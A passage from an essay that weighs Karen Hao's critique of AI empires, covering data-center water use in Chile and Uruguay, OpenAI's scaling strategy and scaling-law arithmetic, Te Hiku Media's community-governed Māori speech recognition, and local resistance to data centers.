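This difference helps Hao's case about Cerrillos. If the American ratios hold there, a data center drawing only a fifth of its maximum would still evaporate about 800 million liters a year. Cerrillos households withdraw almost five times as much water as that data center would, but they would consume only 250 to 760 million liters. So the claim that Google could have used more water than the residents may be true of consumption, even on Masley's assumption. The calculation is approximate, partly because treated household water may not return to the aquifer it came from.

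### Pena's lawsuit in Uruguay

Google announced its Uruguayan data center in 2020 and chose a site in Canelones, near Montevideo. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher who regularly checked the environment ministry's website for large industrial projects, saw that the water figures were confidential. About twenty of his earlier information requests had succeeded, but the ministry refused his request for these figures. BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble* reports that the ministry called them a trade secret. A lawyer friend helped Pena sue for free, relying on a clause about water in Uruguay's constitution. He won in March 2023, four months after suing.

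The figures showed that Google planned to use 7.6 million liters (two million gallons) of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. Soon afterward the drought became so severe that salty water came out of taps in much of Montevideo, and thousands of people protested. *In Latin America data centre plans fuel water worries* (The Star, 2023) quotes Fabiana Molina, who ran a soup kitchen for children outside the capital, as saying that Google's 7.6 million liters would be "squandered".

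Hao doesn't say how large this was compared with the city's supply. Montevideo's system provides about 500,000 cubic meters a day, so Google's figure is about 1.5 percent. Masley assumes that this figure was also a maximum and puts normal use at about 0.3 percent. But the maximum matters more here than in Cerrillos, where the water would have come from an aquifer. An aquifer falls gradually as people pump from it, so the total over the years matters most. Google's Uruguayan data center would have used the public network, which has to meet everyone's demand on the hottest day. Han and colleagues argue that annual totals hide this problem.

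Google had not built anything when the tap water turned salty, so it did not cause the shortage, and the book doesn't claim it did. Hao blames climate change and the state's allocation of more than 80 percent of the country's fresh water to industry, mainly export farming. Masley replies that basically every country divides its water this way. That makes Uruguay look less unusual, but people drinking salty water could still reasonably object to another large industrial user.

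Google withdrew the plan and proposed a single air-cooled building with a third of the original capacity. The ministry approved it in July 2024 and construction started the next month, at a cost of $850 million, according to BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter*. The start of construction is the last confirmed step. Air cooling solves the water problem but uses more electricity, as Quaiser and Mergenthaler (2025) point out in *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US*. Han and colleagues cite one company's estimate that evaporative cooling cuts power demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks at its Louisiana sites.

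### How much of this is due to AI?

Hao writes that AI hardware requires an "extraordinary volume of minerals including copper and lithium", and lists the computers, cables, power lines, batteries and backup generators that contain them. Chile is a leading producer of both metals, so they belong in a chapter about the plunder of its land.

However, her paragraph gives no figure for AI's share of demand, and without one nobody can say how much Chilean mining AI is responsible for. Copper also goes into houses, cars and electricity grids, and most lithium goes into batteries for electric vehicles. Chile was exporting copper long before computers existed. AI certainly adds to demand, but a new power line may serve both a data center and a town, so even a careful estimate of AI's share would have to divide the copper between them.

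Copper and lithium would be better evidence for Hao than water if their connection to AI were easier to measure. García Domínguez, who is sympathetic to the colonial interpretation, notes that extractivism usually means shipping raw materials abroad, while a data center uses water on the spot and exports data. Copper and lithium fit that definition much better.

Neither of the Google projects was primarily an AI project. Google proposed both before ChatGPT existed, and Context reported that the Uruguayan one would handle requests for YouTube, Gmail and Search. The projects are good evidence of how a technology company gets land and water in South America, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's decision to build ever-larger models has done there.

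### Secrecy and bargaining power

Even a data center that takes 1 or 2 percent of a city's water can be a bad deal for residents, and they can't judge that without knowing the amount. Officials in the United States have also withheld such figures. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a monthslong legal battle with The Oregonian to avoid disclosing a Google data center's water use, which it too called a trade secret, according to WIRED. After the lawsuit, Google began publishing figures for its data centers. Masley's estimate for Cerrillos uses a figure from Google's Oregon site, so the argument that the volumes are modest depends on the kind of disclosure that companies and officials resisted.

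The Oregon case also suggests that secrecy isn't specific to poor or formerly colonized countries. It fits a simpler explanation, that secrecy arises when a large company negotiates with a small public body that badly wants the investment.

The water figure for Cerrillos was in a public filing, but residents could do little about it. They missed out on their formal consultation by a day, and the water authority reversed its objection within a week on the basis of unpaid fees. The court later made up for some of this. But Roa Núñez (2026) reports in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* that the government of Gabriel Boric, Chile's president until March 2026, also changed the rules on which projects need an assessment. One change raised the limit for fuel storage to 1,000 tonnes, and Google's original plan involved more than 870 tonnes of diesel.

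Chile may have decided the investment was worth it, which would support the objection that host countries are simply trading. The residents who had fought for a stricter assessment got no assessment. In August 2026 a group of civil organizations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to make Chile explain the changes, which they say the government tailored to data centers.

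## Did AI have to be built at this scale, and could community-governed AI replace it?

Google planned its data centers in Chile and Uruguay before the AI boom, so they aren't evidence of what scaling has done. Hao's argument about AI itself starts with OpenAI, which bet early on that it could reach AGI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. She thinks OpenAI had other options and that other options still exist today.

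### OpenAI's bet

OpenAI's founders wanted to reach AGI before Google. Hao told Hendrix that the company decided to "blow up" its models, data and supercomputers to stay ahead. According to Deck, staff liked to say that the secret of their work, the word "scale", would fit on a grain of rice.

Donations could not pay for this. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept legal control. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars four months later. The nonprofit's control turned out to be weak. When its board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission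 as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit kept formal control and about a quarter of the shares.

Rivals followed once ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google's managers issued a "code red" within weeks, and Meta turned from virtual worlds to AI. In Dessewffy's reading, OpenAI first chose to scale because it believed that larger models were the way to AGI, but once it had competitors, and customers and investors to keep, it had to continue scaling, and so did everyone else.

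This is convincing as history, but it doesn't show that AI would have stayed small without OpenAI. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already shown in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that errors fall predictably as training data grows. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, the same year. Another company would probably have tried scaling up later. Hao herself told the Turkish news site Bianet that Silicon Valley's incentives make any organization there highly unlikely to keep putting its mission above profit. If she is right, OpenAI's decisions affected the timing of the race more than whether it happened.

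### Why each improvement costs ten times as much

OpenAI's researchers found a formula for scaling in January 2020, ten months after the company had changed its structure to pay for it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models and measured how well each one predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their measure was "loss", which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. Loss fell smoothly with more data, more computing power or a larger model, as long as nothing else held the model back. For computing power, the relationship was:

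L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

L is the loss, and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days, assuming researchers divide it optimally between model size and training. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. Because the exponent is so small, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of only about 11 percent.

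| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Average probability given to the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

A laboratory that has spent $1 million on computing power would therefore have to spend $10 million to reduce the loss by another 11 percent, and $100 million for the 11 percent after that. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. Deck writes that performance improves "proportionally" as these inputs grow, which makes scaling sound far cheaper than it is. OpenAI kept paying because small reductions in loss came with useful new abilities. GPT-3, for instance, could translate or answer questions after seeing only a few examples.

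Training methods have changed since then. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra computing power on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that the training data should grow as fast as the model. Their model outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power. Since 2024 companies have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and on letting models reason for longer before answering.

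Training has also become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Companies could have used these savings to shrink their data centers, but they mostly used them to build better models. This supports Hao's view that the industry's size is partly a choice.

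### Te Hiku Media's speech recognizer

Hao told the AI Now Institute that she wants smaller, more specialized models, with more participation from the people who will use them or "have the models used on them". She points to Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that documents how specialized models can help run electricity grids, buildings and traffic, and to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. Her main example is from New Zealand.

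Te Hiku Media is a charity in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that broadcasts in te reo Māori (the Māori language). It belongs to five local iwi (tribes), according to a media release on the website of RNZ, the public broadcaster. Colonial policies had almost destroyed the language. The station's archive, which goes back to 1990, includes recordings of elders whose speech learners want to imitate. The station wanted to transcribe the recordings so that people could use them, but few people know the language well enough to transcribe them, and fewer have the time.

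According to Hao, Te Hiku first asked its community whether it wanted an AI model, then explained what AI was and why it needed data. In 2018 it ran a ten-day recording drive. Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, counts more than 2,500 participants and 200,000 phrases. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) puts the total at more than 300 hours of labeled speech, or about seven minutes per person. This was enough to build the first Māori speech recognizer.

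Te Hiku then spent years improving the speech recognition model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent on the station's own test. The usual accuracy figures are 92 percent for Māori, which is slightly better than that test result, but only 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. A transcript of an ordinary bilingual conversation would therefore still need a lot of correction.

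Leoni and colleagues also give an example of community control in practice. The engineers had built a new version that fixed a problem with transcripts losing text when a second person began speaking, and its error rate was lower. But people in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version no longer handled their accent reliably. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the problem. Two or three language specialists held the model back until the engineers had added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The specialists would not have delayed the release over another new error, a confusion of two tense markers, because either one was grammatical. A developer who looked only at the error rate would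 have released a model that was worse for the station's own listeners.

Te Hiku controls the data under a Kaitiakitanga license, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The license allows others to use the data only for the benefit of Māori, and it also covers partnerships with outside agencies, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. *Power to the People?* (2022) says that Māori had to actively keep companies from getting the recordings. It also says that the speakers came from across Newzealand, while Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the north. Hao's phrase "the community" doesn't make clear who represents whom, though Te Hiku has a much better answer to that question than a technology company does.

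The project is small compared with OpenAI, but it wasn't cheap. In 2019 the government awarded it NZ$13 million over seven years from 2020, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*, and that period is nearly over. Public funding is also uncertain for the radio stations behind such work. In 2026 the national Māori radio network, chaired by Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones, was considering a lawsuit over a possible loss of funding, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news*.

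The work has continued. Te Hiku has an app for practicing pronunciation and has contributed to a pronunciation coach described in the University of Auckland's *Technologies a boost for te reo Māori learning* (2025). Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Te Hiku also wants to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. Others are following the same principles. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026), a repost from IEEE Spectrum, describes a new Māori voice model whose developer wants the iwi, not his university, to have guardianship of it. A local company has donated a year of hosting and computing power for the model. Waatea News' *Māori-Owned Data Network Launches In Push For Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports on a storage network that lets iwi choose where to keep their data.

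### Does scale work?

Hao thinks AGI is too speculative to justify the cost of pursuing it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said that about 75 percent of experienced researchers outside the industry's influence do not think the field is on the path to AGI, and she called AGI a "tiny possibility". She was probably referring to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a narrower claim than hers, and even if most experts thought AGI unlikely, it wouldn't follow that the chance is tiny.

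Her best-known version of the argument is also older than it may seem. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she says the concept of AGI is "not one that's scientifically grounded." The July 3, 2026 broadcast was a repeat. The Singju Post has a transcript of the July 4, 2025 broadcast, in which the host says Hao came into the studio that May. Democracy Now! posted another part of the conversation, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), on June 4, 2025.

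In July 2025, two months after Hao recorded the interview, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the specialized proof software that DeepMind had used a year earlier.

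These results show that people who expected scaling to produce remarkable abilities had good reasons for it. They don't establish that AGI is near, since OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and few employers pay for proofs. Still, they make Dessewffy's complaint that Hao never assesses whether AGI is plausible more serious. If the chance of AGI is tiny, it justifies almost no present harm. If the chance is substantial, Hao needs to argue either that the companies could pursue AGI without the harm or that the benefits would not reach the people harmed. Her reporting from Nairobi gives her a good start on the first argument, because paying the labelers more would not have slowed OpenAI down.

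Hao told Bianet that the stories of utopia and apocalypse both present AI as all-powerful and distract from present harms, though she accepts that many people sincerely believe them. According to Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025), she thinks the real risks are already here. But some people who warn about losing control of AI point to problems in current training methods. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training rewards models for what people can measure, which may differ from what they want, and that people could gradually lose control as a result. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has warned that nobody yet knows how to keep control of systems smarter than people.

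Executives can use such warnings to argue that only they should build the technology, as OpenAI did. But the warnings are also an argument against letting companies race to build it, and people who fear an AI takeover could support many of the same limits as people who fear for Cerrillos's aquifer.

### Do people need models this large?

Even if scale works, most of Hao's examples don't use it. A grid operator doesn't need a chatbot to predict demand. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a leading chatbot, and it won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold came from Google's own laboratory, so a small model isn't necessarily under a community's control. Hao tends to treat small scale and community control as if they went together.

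Small models cannot yet replace large ones for work that draws on many kinds of knowledge, such as writing software in an unfamiliar language or finding a proof in a field where nobody knows which method will succeed. Te Hiku's approach does not meet this need. Dessewffy asks under what conditions alternative projects could become a real counterweight to the large companies, and says Hao addresses this only indirectly. He adds that for most users, AI is a convenience and not a political issue.

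Te Hiku's history supports his doubts. Its first model used a design from Baidu, and a later one used a design from Google, with software from Nvidia. Its license also could not keep Māori speech out of larger models. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper, its general speech recognizer, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2 percent of Whisper's data, but it was more than four times what the volunteers had recorded in 2018. Te Hiku's staff objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Even if a community refuses to hand over its archive, it needs help from the law to withdraw what is already online.

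So Te Hiku is better evidence that community-governed AI can exist alongside large models than that it could replace them. Other arrangements fall between community and corporate control. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) describes a partnership between Google and the Māori Language Commission, a public body, to correct how the app pronounces place names. The commission has a say in how a global product treats the language, but Google still owns the product.

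### Who should decide?

Hao's strongest point does not depend on the answers to the other two questions. Even if large models are useful, people have reason to want a say in who bears the burdens they create. If AGI is possible, it matters even more that a few executives don't decide everything. Her remedies follow the three axes of power in her book, as Dessewffy summarizes them.

For knowledge, Hao wants funding for research that companies don't control, especially on methods that need less data and energy. She also wants independent tests of corporate models and disclosure of their training data. For resources, she wants unions, updated copyright law, supply chains that outsiders can inspect, and stronger protection for data workers and for artists whose work companies have used. For influence, she wants broad education about how AI works and its limits, so that the public stops treating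 it as magic.

Much of this requires legislation. Hao told Hendrix that she used to answer questions about solutions with "regulation at the federal level", but now thinks people can't rely on leadership from the top. She would rather people use their control over what the companies need. Writers can strike, artists can sue or alter their images to spoil them as training data, and towns can refuse data centers. She hasn't ruled out later regulation, since she hopes this pressure will prepare the ground for a better government. Still, Dessewffy is right that Hao's account of the companies' power also explains why these reforms are so hard to win.

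A case in Arizona suggests that pressure from residents can work. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center planned for land that the city would have annexed, after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. Their objections were ordinary local grievances, and there's no evidence that Hao's book influenced the result. But the case fits her claim that communities have more power than the companies would like them to think.

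Such victories have limits. Project Blue's developer went ahead with plans for an air-cooled version outside the city limits. Opponents in Cerrillos and Uruguay got Google to change its cooling system, but not to give up on building there. A company that loses a vote in one town can look for another, perhaps in a country where residents have less say. City councils also don't decide what a company trains in its data centers or how much it pays the people who label the data.

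Hao went further in an August 2026 interview with the Indian magazine The Caravan, Mahale's *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she said. That fits Te Hiku, whose users, speakers and language experts largely belong to the same people. It is harder to apply to a general model that people use worldwide. Even if a town's voters welcome a data center, the models that run there may affect people who have no vote on it, such as a translator in Nairobi or the staff of a radio station in Kaitaia.
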